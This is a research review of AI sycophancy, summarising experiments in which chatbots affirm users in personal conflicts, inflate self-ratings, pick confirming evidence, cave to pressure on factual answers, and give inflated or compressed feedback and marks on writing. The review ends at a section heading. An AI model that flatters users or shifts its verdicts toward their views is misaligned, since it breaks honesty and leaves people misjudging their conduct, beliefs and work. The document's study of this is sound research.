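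Two features of the method make the gap harder to interpret. The rates exclude replies that neither endorsed nor rejected the action, which leaves only 885 of the 3,027 general advice questions for the typical model. The human rate for the Reddit posts is zero because the researchers chose posts where the community had sided against the writer. Even so, a good adviser should have sided with those writers much less than half the time, unless Reddit's verdicts were often wrong. Cheng and colleagues got similar results when they used paid online raters as the standard instead.

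### Feeling in the right

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma where most people had judged them in the wrong, and read a reply that either affirmed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot over eight turns. The table shows how much higher or lower people scored on seven-point scales after affirming replies than after critical ones.

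| Experiment | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship | Likelihood of using the adviser again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma, warm or machine-like style (804 people) | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.83 |
| Imagined dilemma, supposedly human or AI adviser (801 people) | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.96 |
| Real conflict, live chat (800 people) | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.61 |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict. Of those who had received criticism, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received affirmation. These figures are useful because they are based on what people wrote, not just on how they rated themselves.

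In the imagined dilemmas, participants who felt more in the right were probably more mistaken, since most people had sided against the character. The real conflicts had no such majority verdict to compare against. Some participants may have been right, and a chatbot that criticised them may have talked them into an apology they didn't owe.

The experiments also had no neutral adviser. In the live chats, the average rating was about 5.2 after affirmation and 4.2 after criticism, but nobody knows what it would have been after a neutral conversation. If the neutral rating is close to 5.2, criticism made people doubt themselves and affirmation had little effect. Cheng and colleagues explain that a neutral condition was hard to create because participants often took replies meant to be neutral as approval.

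Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, did create a neutral chatbot, by generating ordinary replies and having a model remove any affirming language. In one of their experiments, 1,099 people discussed a conflict with either this chatbot or a sycophantic one. After a single conversation, people who used the sycophantic chatbot didn't blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than people who used the neutral one. Both sets of results can be correct, because blaming someone else isn't the same as feeling in the right. But criticism probably accounts for part of the difference that Cheng and colleagues found.

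Telling people that the adviser was an AI made them trust it less, but it didn't reduce the effect on their judgment. A "written by AI" label may therefore do little to prevent inflated self-ratings. This is a weak test of labels in general, though, because the label doesn't tell people that the advice is flattering.

### Better than average after a chat about politics

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports a more direct test of the effect on self-image, in three experiments with a total of 3,285 Americans. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the design.

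In the first experiment, 1,083 people had a short discussion with GPT-4o. One group discussed gun control with a chatbot instructed to validate their views, another with a chatbot instructed to question them, and a third with the ordinary model. A control group chatted about owning cats and dogs. The second experiment repeated this with 1,019 people, the newer GPT-5 model, and the topics of abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. The third involved 1,183 people and used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini. This one had no ordinary chatbot and compared chatbots that offered facts with chatbots that only validated or disagreed.

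Sycophantic chatbots made people's political attitudes more extreme and more certain, and disagreeable ones did the opposite. People who talked to a sycophantic chatbot also rated themselves further above the average person on desirable traits, including intelligence and empathy. Participants were randomly assigned to groups, and a few minutes of chat about abortion or gun control can't have made them more intelligent or empathetic, so the higher ratings are inflated on average, though not necessarily for every individual.

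Strikingly, self-ratings rose when chatbots instructed to be sycophantic talked with users about politics. Perhaps someone who hears that their view of gun control is thoughtful concludes that they are a thoughtful person. However, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) point out in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* that Rathje and colleagues found no effect of the standard models on political attitudes.

Participants saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. One likely reason is that people consider their own opinions accurate, so a chatbot that supplies facts supporting them seems accurate too. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people likewise described affirming chatbots as "objective", "fair" or "honest". Those who saw the chatbot as more objective were more affected by its affirmation.

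The bias is also hard for users to spot within one conversation, because they describe a quarrel only once and see only the verdict in their own favour. Researchers can detect it by describing each quarrel to a model twice, once from each side, and counting how often both people are told they did nothing wrong. Naveed and Fain included such a test.

### Three weeks of affirmation

A rise in self-ratings right after a chat could disappear by the next morning. Ibrahim and colleagues ran the best available test of whether it builds up over repeated chats. They recruited a sample of Americans representative in age, gender and ethnicity, and 1,364 took part. Some had 12 conversations over three weeks with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, while a control group had none. The researchers chose personal topics on which uncritical support could be harmful, such as ending a friendship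 or neglecting sleep.

At the end, people in the sycophantic group rated themselves further above the average person than people in the neutral group did, but the difference was 0.06 standard deviations and could be chance (p = 0.263). The 95% confidence interval, estimated from the p-value, is about −0.05 to 0.17, so the study is evidence against a large lasting effect but doesn't rule out a small one. The difference was larger when people compared themselves with specific people in their lives (0.11, p = 0.080), but that could also be chance.

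This result may mean that the inflation found by Rathje and colleagues fades quickly. But the studies differ in other ways, including the topics users discussed. Someone discussing whether to abandon a friend has less reason to feel clever and kind than someone whose political views have just been approved, even if the chatbot is equally supportive of both.

In a separate experiment, 391 people rated the sycophantic chatbot 0.73 standard deviations higher than the neutral one on esteem support, which includes recognising a person's strengths. Although people felt appreciated, affirmation didn't clearly raise self-ratings in the long study. This fits the finding by Swann and colleagues that people can enjoy praise without believing it.

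The longer study did find a different harm. On a seven-point scale, people in the sycophantic group rated their satisfaction with their real-world social interactions at 5.51, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, though they spent no less time with others. Their lower satisfaction was statistically associated with a smaller gap between how well they felt understood by people and by the chatbot. This resembles the comparison effect, except that friends and family look worse compared with the chatbot, rather than the real self looking worse compared with a portrait. The difference is small, the researchers had classed the measure as exploratory, and the explanation comes from a mediation analysis, so the finding needs replication.

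Three weeks is also short compared with how long people use chatbots. The researchers cleared the chat history after every conversation, whereas many products now keep information about their users from one conversation to the next. A chatbot with a record of someone's successes over months could offer praise that sounds much better informed.

### How a careful reasoner can be misled

Vanity isn't needed for a sycophantic chatbot to mislead someone. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show that it can happen to a person who weighs evidence perfectly but doesn't know how the chatbot chose it. They use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs:

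new belief in a hypothesis ∝ old belief × probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true

Consider a game in which a hidden rule produces sets of three numbers, and the first set is 2-4-6. The player thinks two rules are equally likely. The narrow rule is "even numbers that go up by two", and the broad rule, which is the true one, is "any even numbers". With the even numbers from 2 to 20, the narrow rule allows 8 sets and the broad rule allows 1,000, counting every order and allowing repeats.

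The player guesses the narrow rule, and a sycophantic chatbot picks 8-10-12, an example that fits the guess. If the player believes the example was drawn at random from those the true rule allows, its probability is 1 in 8 under the narrow rule and 1 in 1,000 under the broad one. The odds in favor of the narrow rule rise from even to 125 to 1, so the player is now 99% sure of the wrong answer.

8-10-12 does obey the true rule, so the chatbot hasn't lied. The player is wrong only about how the chatbot chose it. A player who knew that the chatbot would pick a fitting example whichever rule was true would learn nothing from 8-10-12 and stay at 50%. An unbiased source would draw at random from the 1,000 even sets, and 992 of those would rule out the narrow rule.

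Batista and Griffiths also prove that a whole population of such players gets no nearer to the truth, on average:

expected belief after the chatbot's evidence = belief before it

In the example, half the players guess the narrow rule and become nearly certain of it. The other half guess the broad rule, see examples drawn from it, and nearly all become certain of it. The average belief in the narrow rule is still exactly 50%, but almost every player is now sure of the rule they guessed first, regardless of which rule is true.

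United Nations University's *The echo chamber in your pocket* describes a related model by Chandra and colleagues. In it, the user responds to each validation with a bolder version of the idea, and the chatbot validates that too. Both models show that being rational does not guarantee protection, but they do not measure how often real users end up in this position.

### The rule-discovery experiment

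Batista and Griffiths tested their account with 557 people, who played a version of this game with GPT-5.1. The true rule was that all three numbers must be even. Over three rounds, players saw a set of numbers, guessed the rule, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to be right.

| Where the later sets came from | Players who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed list of random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
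| A chatbot told to contradict the player's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| A chatbot told to confirm the player's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| A chatbot with no instructions on choosing sets | 5.9% | +5.4 |

Players did about as badly with the ordinary chatbot as with the one instructed to confirm their guesses. Players who saw random sets found the rule five times as often, and most of those who didn't find it still learned that their guess was doubtful.

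The evidence for the rise in confidence is strong, but the evidence on discovery depends on which groups one compares. The difference between the confirming and contradicting chatbots could easily be chance (p = 0.143). The difference between the ordinary chatbot and the random list is clear (p < 0.001), though the researchers hadn't planned that comparison. In the random group, 16% of players quit before giving a final confidence rating, compared with 2% in the confirming group, which may have distorted the random group's average confidence.

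A fifth group played with a chatbot told to make them feel intelligent and correct, and 11.8% of them found the rule. Players with the ordinary chatbot did no better, so praise doesn't seem to have kept players from the answer, and the choice of examples mattered more.

People have little emotional stake in number games, but the same process could affect a user's self-image. Suppose a man suspects that he is unusually perceptive about people and asks a chatbot whether his stories about colleagues support that. The chatbot lists three occasions when he read someone correctly. All three are real, but he has forgotten or never noticed the times he was wrong, and the chatbot doesn't ask about them. He ends up more confident in his ability without having learned anything new about it.

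### When a flattering adviser still helps

Conlon and Schwardmann provide the strongest evidence against the more pessimistic predictions. In March 2026 they gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each, drawn from a set of 30 that included investing money, estimating a tax bill and sharing cash with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Chance then determined whether they decided immediately, talked to an ordinary chatbot for a few minutes, or talked to one with extra instructions to make them feel confident in their leaning.

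The ordinary chatbot flattered users on average in all 30 tasks, and 62% of the arguments it raised supported the user's leaning. Yet users who leaned in opposite directions ended up closer together, when simply following the chatbot should have moved them further apart.

| Adviser | Arguments that supported the user's leaning | Gap between the two sides' final choices (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
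| None | n/a | 1.03 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 62% | 0.81 |
| More sycophantic chatbot | 77% | 1.00 |

Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82% expected the ordinary chatbot to widen the gap. The gap most likely narrowed because the other 38% of the arguments included points people hadn't considered. On questions with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot also reduced errors by 0.12 standard deviations. Most of these benefits disappeared with the more sycophantic chatbot, but it didn't leave the two sides further apart than no chatbot did.

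The more sycophantic chatbot raised people's certainty more than the ordinary chatbot did and reduced their errors less, although the difference in errors wasn't always statistically significant. This supports Batista and Griffiths, since the extra sycophancy made people more confident without making them more accurate, even in an experiment where AI advice mostly helped.

These decisions seldom involve a person's self-image. Someone choosing between a fund and a savings account, for example, can accept a counterargument without much injury to their pride. Conlon and Schwardmann say that flattery could do more harm where identity or ego is involved. Their results are therefore weak evidence about self-ratings, though they are good evidence about advice in general.

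They also found that the balance of arguments best predicted the effect on decisions, and flattering language predicted it least. In the third experiment by Rathje and colleagues, one-sided facts made attitudes more extreme, while validation mainly made the chat more enjoyable. Praise could still be harmful when someone asks how good they are at something, because the praise is then the substance of the answer.

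A group at the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy is studying this distinction between what a chatbot says and how it says it. LaMontagne reports that Sinan Aral, Raphaël Raux and Rui Zuo distinguish "numerical" sycophancy, where the model moves its answer towards the user's belief, from "verbal" sycophancy, meaning flattery, reassurance and a pleasant tone. They plan to adjust both kinds in a chatbot's answers, ask users how confident they are at the start and how much sycophancy they notice, and measure how good the users' decisions are. Raux compares a chatbot to a friend whose advice is easier to take when it is given kindly.

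The project had no results when LaMontagne wrote about it. Its premise is reasonable when applied to tone, since a nervous new employee may listen better to a gentle correction. But the verbal category includes both kindness and flattery. Telling the new employee that a poor report is excellent gives them a false view of their work, even if every number in the answer is right.

### Do people want more flattery?

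Experiments seem to give conflicting results on whether users prefer sycophantic chatbots. Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try unlabeled sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best, not that it gave the most useful advice. But Conlon and Schwardmann's participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one.

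The results probably differ because the studies used different comparison chatbots. Conlon and Schwardmann compared extra flattery with a chatbot that already flattered, whereas the other team had removed the affirming language from its neutral chatbot. Naveed and Fain's results fit this explanation. In their study, 200 people each discussed policy questions with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. People found the version instructed to put accuracy first less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, but they didn't rate the two sycophantic versions reliably higher than the ordinary model.

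Users may therefore dislike disagreement more than they enjoy additional praise. If so, a company that follows user ratings has a reason to avoid praise as excessive as the GPT-4o update's, but little reason to make its chatbot more candid. Offering a choice of personalities, as OpenAI proposed after the rollback, won't necessarily help, since many people would choose the flattering one.

### Newer models and possible fixes

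Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the opening messages from their experiment to 54 other models from eight companies. Every model raised more arguments for the user's leaning than against it and flattered users on average. Newer models weren't clearly worse. One-sidedness has risen slightly since 2024, but the increase could be chance (p = 0.136), and flattery showed no significant trend. The prompts asked for replies of about two sentences, and about a quarter of the replies contained no identifiable argument and counted as balanced, so the scores may understate how one-sided a longer answer would be. The comparison also predates models released in the second half of 2026.

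Naveed and Fain published more recent measurements in November 2026, though only for GPT-5.4-mini, a smaller model. They tested how often the model matched a user's stated opinion about research on language technology. They also asked it factual questions and had a simulated user push repeatedly for a wrong answer.

| Instructions to the model | Matched the user's opinion | Correct answers under pressure |
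|---|---|---|
| Put accuracy before agreement | 54.8% | 81.9% |
| None | 71.7% | 59.6% |
| Put agreement and validation first | 89.5% | 8.7% |

A written instruction therefore made a large difference without retraining. But most users will never write one, and these tests measure agreement rather than praise.

Changes to training can also reduce sycophancy. In 2023, a team at Google made models agree less with users' opinions by training them on artificial examples in which the opinion gave no clue to the right answer. But Ibrahim and colleagues cite their own research showing that training models to be warmer can make them less accurate and more sycophantic, which is a problem for companies that want a friendly product.

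Much less is known about which changes have worked in the chatbots people actually use. Raux told LaMontagne that developers aren't very open about how they adjust sycophancy in leading models, or whether the adjustments help. To find out whether a new version inflates users' self-image, a company could randomly assign people to the old or new version for a month, then compare their ratings of their own abilities with their test scores.

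## Inflated feedback on writing

What users say about a text can change the feedback a chatbot gives on it. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues asked five assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, to comment on maths solutions, arguments and poems. They repeated each request with an extra sentence saying that the user had written the text, had not written it, liked it or disliked it, then used GPT-4 to judge whether the sentence made the comments more positive. The assistants tended to give more positive feedback on texts that users said they liked or had written, and more negative feedback on texts they said they disliked.

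Naveed and Fain repeated the test in 2026 with GPT-5.4-mini, both without special instructions and with an instruction to put accuracy before agreement. The table shows how often the extra sentence made the feedback more positive, excluding ties. If the sentence had no effect, every figure would be about 50%.

| Sentence added to the request | No instructions | Accuracy first |
|---|---|---|
| "I really like" the text | 94.7% | 65.2% |
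| "I wrote" the text | 79.5% | 64.4% |
| "I did not write" the text | 45.6% | 48.0% |
| "I really dislike" the text | 2.2% | 7.1% |

Feedback changed more when users said they liked a text than when they said they wrote it. A student who wants a candid opinion can leave out both statements and doesn't need to pretend that someone else wrote the essay. Instructing the AI to be accurate reduced the bias but didn't remove it.

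These figures show how often the feedback became more positive, not by how much. A good teacher also words criticism more gently when the author is present, and the test would count that as a change even if the teacher's opinion of the essay stayed the same. Marks are better evidence of inflated judgement because researchers can compare them with marks given by people.

### AI marks beside human marks

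Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark 761 psychology assignments from three British universities. Staff had already marked them out of 100. In Britain, a mark of 70 or more earns a First, the top class of degree, and a mark below 40 is a fail.

| Mark from staff | Average difference in the AI mark |
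|---|---|
| Below 50 | +11.6 |
| 50 to 59 | +2.9 |
| 60 to 64 | −1.7 |
| 65 to 69 | −3.9 |
| 70 or more | −11.9 |

At every university, each model's average mark was slightly lower than the staff average. But the models gave most essays a mark near 61, which was too high for weak essays and too low for strong ones. When staff marks for two essays differed by 10 points, the AI marks typically differed by only 2.5 to 3.

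Human error explains part of this. Some essays that staff gave a 45 had an unusually strict marker, so a second marker, human or AI, would tend to score them higher. In earlier studies that Corsi and colleagues cite, the correlation between two people's marks for the same work ranged from 0.47 to 0.93. If both people's marks were equally spread out, a second human marker would put the two essays 4.7 to 9.3 points apart, which is still much further apart than the models put them. The sample is also narrower than its 761 assignments suggest, because only 125 students, all volunteers, wrote them, according to the University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays*.

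Corsi and colleagues tried 27 versions of the marking instructions. Giving the models the university's full marking criteria helped none of them and made Gemini less accurate. Telling them not to cluster marks in the middle of the range didn't help either. Averaging the three models' marks did not solve the problem, because the models tended to make the same mistakes.

The AI marks also followed the surface of the writing more closely than staff marks did. The three models' average marks correlated with 20 of 33 measured features, such as vocabulary and sentence complexity, while staff marks correlated with only five. Averaging strengthens correlations by removing noise, so this comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference. Still, polishing the sentences of a badly argued essay may raise its AI mark. The results for essay length were mixed in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic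 Rubrics* (2026), where an older open-weight model's scores correlated with length less than human scores did in one collection (0.47 versus 0.71) and more in another (0.33 versus 0.18).

Other comparisons also find that AI markers differ from people, but not that they are generally more generous. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models score 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's university entrance exam. Eleven were harsher than the human reference, by up to 189 points out of 1,000, and one was 30 points more lenient. Eleven of the models also scored 1,400 English school essays, and all were harsher than trained raters on every set. However, the models gave the weakest Portuguese essays higher scores than people did. To check whether this was just human error, Sunkavalli sorted the English essays by one rater's scores and compared the models with a second rater.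 The pattern of inflated scores for weak essays held in two of the four English sets, was absent in a third and reversed in the fourth, which consisted of long stories.

Changing models can also look like progress. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite scored the Portuguese essays 125 points higher on average than Nova Lite. A student who resubmitted an unchanged essay after that switch might conclude that they had become a better writer. Average scores fell by 133 points from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, so someone whose tool made that change would probably be surprised by the drop.

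Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* describes a study with the opposite headline, in which two versions of ChatGPT marked 50 bioscience essays and nearly always gave higher marks on average than people did. One essay's AI and human marks were 40 points apart. But here too, weak essays gained and strong ones lost. The models aren't suitable for giving students predicted grades, according to a researcher quoted by Cardiff University. In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026), some models were more generous than two human graders and others stricter. An extreme case comes from physics answers. *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education* (2026) reports that, without marking criteria, ChatGPT-4o's marks roughly followed this line:

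AI mark = 92.35 + 0.0775 × human mark

The model would give about 92 to an answer that a person would mark at zero. It is old, and o3, one of its successors, gave marks much closer to human ones.

### Strict with marks, generous with words

A model that gives a low mark when told to act as an examiner can still praise too much in conversation. Vennemeyer and colleagues found excessive praise in 12% of replies from Claude Sonnet 4.6, 15% from GPT-5.4 and 32% from DeepSeek V4 Flash. The rate depended mostly on the subject. In chemistry, where answers are right or wrong, Claude's rate was 0.3%. For written answers to moral dilemmas, which are more like essays, Claude's rate was 42% and GPT-5.4's was 54%. These figures come from an automated measure. Human annotators flagged fewer of the moral answers, 30% for Claude and 50% for GPT-5.4.

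GPT-5.4's rate of excessive praise rose from 7% to 15% when the researchers added "What do you think?" to the same message. A student pasting in a draft asks roughly the same question.

Like the AI marks, the praise varied too little with what the user's contribution deserved. Vennemeyer and colleagues sorted exchanges into ten groups by how much praise was deserved. By their formula, the top group deserved nearly 200 times as much praise as the bottom one, but GPT-5.4 gave it only about four times as much. The figure of 200 is imprecise because it depends on how they fitted the formula.

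Fiction has no set of correct answers either. For *Help Me Write a Story*, Rashkin, Clark and colleagues (2025) deliberately damaged 1,300 stories and asked models for feedback. Most comments were specific and accurate, but the models often missed the biggest problem and misjudged when to criticise or praise. A writer who gets five correct remarks about word choice and nothing about a missing ending will probably think the story is nearly finished.

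Training can improve feedback on writing. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes models trained with reward models, a general method that can also produce flattery, but using annotations of feedback on stories. In a manual evaluation, only 7.5% of the models' feedback received one of the two lowest scores on a five-point scale. The scores measured overall quality, so a high score doesn't guarantee that the praise was deserved.

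In *LLM-REVal* (2025), AI reviewers gave inflated scores to papers written in an AI-like style and undervalued work that human experts rated highly. An author who has a chatbot polish a paper and then review it may therefore get a better review because of the polish. *Prestige over merit* (2025) cites analyses of more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews, in which reviews written entirely by AI barely distinguished good papers from bad ones. Reviews that people wrote with AI help were more lenient.

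### Who gets the praise

Feedback also changes with the information a model has about the writer. In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) had four older models comment on 600 persuasive essays by American eighth-graders, who are about 13. The researchers kept each essay the same but varied a sentence describing the student, for example as Black, female or unmotivated. They then looked for words that appeared unusually often in the feedback for each description.

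Tan and colleagues conclude that students described as Black, Hispanic, Asian, female, unmotivated or learning-disabled received more praise and less constructive criticism. Feedback for "Black" students contained more words such as "great", "excellent" and "powerful", and fewer words such as "unclear", "evidence" and "should". "Unmotivated" students got more of "let's", "love" and "great", while "motivated" ones got more advice about clarity and structure. But feedback for "Hispanic" students also focused on correcting their English, and students described as low achievers got more disapproval.

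Counting words can't show which version of the feedback was accurate. But the essays were identical, so the differences must come from the descriptions of the students or from chance, and the researchers kept only words with statistically reliable differences. Names that suggest a student's race or gender had smaller and less consistent effects. A school that gives its feedback tool a profile of each student may therefore risk skewing the feedback more than a student who signs an essay does.

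### What praise does to learners

In *The Effects of Feedback Interventions on Performance* (1996), Avraham Kluger and Angelo DeNisi combined 607 results, mostly from comparisons between people who received feedback and people who didn't. Feedback raised performance by 0.41 standard deviations on average, but it lowered performance in more than a third of the results, and random variation between small studies couldn't account for that. Whether the feedback was positive or negative made little difference to its effect.

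Their explanation is that feedback can direct people's attention to the details of a task, to how hard they are trying, or to themselves. "Your second paragraph contradicts your first" directs a writer's attention to the text, while "You're a gifted writer" prompts her to think about whether she is gifted, which leaves less attention for the paragraph. On this account, praise can distract people just as an insult can. The data are consistent with this, since feedback with praise improved performance by only 0.09 standard deviations, compared with 0.34 for feedback without it. However, that comparison is between different studies, which also varied in other ways, and many of them used simple laboratory tasks rather than essays.

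In *Praise for Intelligence Can Undermine Children's Motivation and Performance* (1998), Claudia Mueller and Carol Dweck tested how the content of praise affects children. American children of about 10 or 11 solved some puzzles, and the experimenter told all of them that they had done very well. The experimenter then told some that they must be smart and others that they must have worked hard. All the children did badly on a second, much harder set. On a final set as easy as the first, children praised for intelligence did worse than they had at the start, and children praised for effort did better. After failing, the children praised for intelligence also enjoyed the puzzles less and were less willing to continue than those praised for effort.

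The drop in performance has not replicated well. Yue Li and Timothy Bates (2019) ran three studies with a total of 624 Chinese children and found that praise for intelligence didn't harm their performance. Culture might explain the difference, but the original result is too uncertain to support firm advice. It also has little relevance to most chatbot praise, because Vennemeyer and colleagues found that models mainly overpraise what users produce, with phrases like "a strong, nuanced answer", and seldom call the users themselves clever.

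Eddie Brummelman and colleagues tested inflated praise in *"That's Not Just Beautiful—That's Incredibly Beautiful!"* (2014). In one experiment, 240 children aged 8 to 12 copied a Van Gogh painting. Each child then received either no praise or a note from a supposed professional painter calling the drawing "beautiful" or "incredibly beautiful". When the children chose what to draw next, the stronger compliment made those with low self-esteem more likely to pick easy pictures, perhaps because they feared they couldn't live up to it. It had the opposite effect on children with high self-esteem.

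The paper also found that adults give more inflated praise to children with low self-esteem, whom such praise seems to discourage. Models may do something similar if they respond to a description like "unmotivated" with extra enthusiasm, although an unmotivated student doesn't necessarily have low self-esteem. The experiment measured only one choice of pictures. Because the painter's notes didn't depend on how good the drawings were, it is evidence about extravagant wording rather than about telling someone that bad work is good.

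In an e-mail experiment by Forsyth and colleagues, messages about self-worth lowered weak students' grades, but the experiment didn't test inflated marks. The case against inflated marks rests partly on a simpler argument about when people stop working.

### A draft worth 60

Suppose a student's draft deserves a 60, she wants a 75, and a feedback tool gives it an 80. According to Kluger and DeNisi, people compare feedback with their goal and work to close the gap.

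gap she sees = 75 − 80 = −5

true gap = 75 − 60 = 15

She thinks she has 5 points to spare, so she hands the draft in. If the tool always adds the same amount, she will stop revising once the draft's true worth reaches her goal minus that amount. Here that is 75 − 20 = 55, and her draft was already above 55 before she asked for feedback. If the tool added 10 points instead, she would revise, but only until the draft was worth 65.

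Some people respond to beating a goal by setting a higher one. If an inflated score of 80 makes a student aim for 95, she will keep working, and the flattery will have helped. This seems more likely for a student who loves writing than for one with two other essays due that week.

An accurate mark doesn't guarantee revision either, because she also has to believe she can raise it to 75. Suppose she values reaching 75 at 10 units and an evening without revision at 3. She will revise only if she thinks her chance of success is above 30%. The chances in the table are invented.

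| What the tool tells her | Chance she gives herself | Benefit minus cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| It's an 80 | Already there | −3 | Hands in a 60 |
| It's a 60 | 20% | −1 | Hands in a 60 |
| It's a 70 | 60% | +3 | Revises, but stops at 65 |
| It's a 60, and fixing the argument should bring it to 75 | 60% | +3 | Revises, and may reach 75 |

A discouraged writer gives up whether she hears the plain truth or gets a flattering 80. The 70 is the best case for a white lie, since it gets her to work and improves the essay by 5 points. But the last reply gives her the same hope without a false mark, and she doesn't stop early. It is honest only if fixing the argument would add about 15 points. If it wouldn't, the tool has inflated its forecast instead of the mark, and she may waste the evening.

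Real AI markers would probably treat her draft fairly, since the models that Corsi and colleagues tested gave marks close to those of staff at around 60. The risk is to a student whose draft is worth 45 but who is told it is a 57. Students who do revise may also be discouraged from doing so again. If AI marks respond as weakly to improvements within one essay as they did to differences between essays in the same study, a revision worth 15 points would raise the AI mark by only about 4.

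### Trials of AI writing feedback

Naveed and Fain also ran the most direct test of whether flattering feedback makes people write worse. They asked 198 people to write two e-mails, one complaining to a shop that had sent the wrong headphones and one asking a property manager to deal with noisy neighbours. Participants first wrote without help, then got feedback from GPT-5.4-mini, which was told to be accurate, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic, or was given no such instructions. The AI could comment on the e-mails but not rewrite them. Another model, which was not told which version had given the feedback, scored the drafts from 0 to 5.

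| Instructions to the AI | Words added in revision | Gain in score |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 14.7 | 0.34 |
| None | 8.9 | 0.29 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 6.7 | 0.32 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.8 | 0.24 |

People who used the accurate version added more text than people who used the mildly sycophantic one. But final quality didn't differ reliably between any of the groups, and the confidence intervals rule out differences of more than about 0.2 points between the ordinary model and the others. For short e-mails, then, sycophantic feedback did little or no harm to the final quality.

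However, the design rules out the most likely route to harm, in which a writer reads "this is excellent" and submits immediately, because participants had to ask for feedback at least twice before submitting. The AI was also told to help with grammar, tone and organisation in every condition, and even a flattering reply can contain a useful correction. An essay that needs a new argument would be a harder test than a complaint about headphones.

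Two experiments show that AI feedback can help students revise. In a 2024 experiment by Jennifer Meyer and colleagues, 459 German secondary-school students wrote an essay in English and then revised it, either with comments from GPT-3.5 or without any feedback. Those with comments improved more, by 0.19 standard deviations, and felt more motivated. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (Lu, Ju and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger gain of 0.50 in a randomised trial with 354 American undergraduates. In that trial, teaching assistants could edit or reject the AI's suggestions before students saw them, and the comparison group got feedback from teaching assistants working without AI. This is good evidence for giving human markers an AI helper, but the trial didn't test how students respond to unfiltered praise.

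Students can produce better revisions with an AI tool without becoming better writers, so researchers have to test them without the tool to measure their progress. Juan Escalante and colleagues (2023) followed 48 university students learning English for six weeks and found no difference in progress between those with feedback from GPT-4 and those with a human tutor. The study could easily have missed a difference, because it had so few students and didn't assign them to groups at random. In a larger experiment by Ali Darvishi and colleagues (2024), 1,625 students commented on each other's work, with automated prompts to help them improve their comments. When the researchers removed the prompts for some students after four weeks, the quality of those students' comments fell, which suggests that they had been relying on the prompts instead of learning from them.

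Students' opinions of their own skill are the least studied outcome. *Making AI-Generated Feedback Matter* (2026) compares three ways of organising AI feedback and reports that students were highly confident in their self-assessments under all three, averaging between 4.0 and 4.2 out of 5. That confidence could reflect either good judgement or inflation unless the self-assessments are compared with an independent mark. In *Student Evaluation of Repeated AI Feedback Across a Semester of Writing*, Karjus, Leoste and Õun (2026) analysed almost 3,000 appraisals by 283 Estonian students. The students found the feedback unhelpful about a tenth of the time, and more often towards the end of the semester. They may have become more discerning or grown tired of the exercise.

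### Changing the tone without changing the verdict

Companies often defend praise as a way of keeping users motivated. Testing whether this requires inflated praise means separating the warmth of the tone from the generosity of the judgement. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that their instructions changed both together, so their results can't show which one made people rate the accurate chatbot as less respectful. Experiments with feedback from humans have separated the two more cleanly.

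Anastasiya Lipnevich and Jeffrey Smith (2009) had 464 American college students write an essay for an exam and revise it a week later. Some got detailed comments, which they believed came from either their instructor or a computer. Some also saw a provisional grade, and some got a sentence of praise. Detailed comments produced by far the largest improvement. Showing a grade generally reduced the improvement, though praise softened that effect. Students did best with detailed comments and no grade or praise. A tool that opens with a grade and praise may therefore make its detailed comments less effective, even when both are accurate.

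Reviewers can also make criticism bearable by means other than praise. In *The Mentor's Dilemma* (1999), Geoffrey Cohen, Claude Steele and Lee Ross gave Black and white students at Stanford critical feedback on an essay. The criticism came alone, with general praise, or with a statement that the reviewer had high standards and believed the student could meet them. Black students who got criticism alone were less motivated and suspected more bias than white students who did. Praise helped less than the statement about standards, which closed the gap.

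David Yeager and colleagues (2014) tested the same idea on real revisions. Teachers marked essays by 44 American seventh-graders, who are about 12, and wrote their usual critical comments. The researchers attached a handwritten note to each essay. Half the notes said the teacher was giving these comments because of high expectations and knew the student could meet them. The others said only that the comments were feedback. Among Black students, about 70% of those who got the high-expectations note revised their essays, compared with 17% of those who got the other note. Among white students, the shares were 87% and 62%. Each of these groups had only about ten students, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. A note from a teacher who knows the student may also mean more than the same words from a chatbot that could send them to everyone.

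## Tools that tell users how they rate

People are poor judges of what personality profiles, intelligence quizzes and face-rating apps tell them about themselves, and of a chatbot's answer to "What am I like?" They can check these assessments only against their own opinion of themselves, whereas a student can check feedback on an essay against the essay.

### One profile for 39 students

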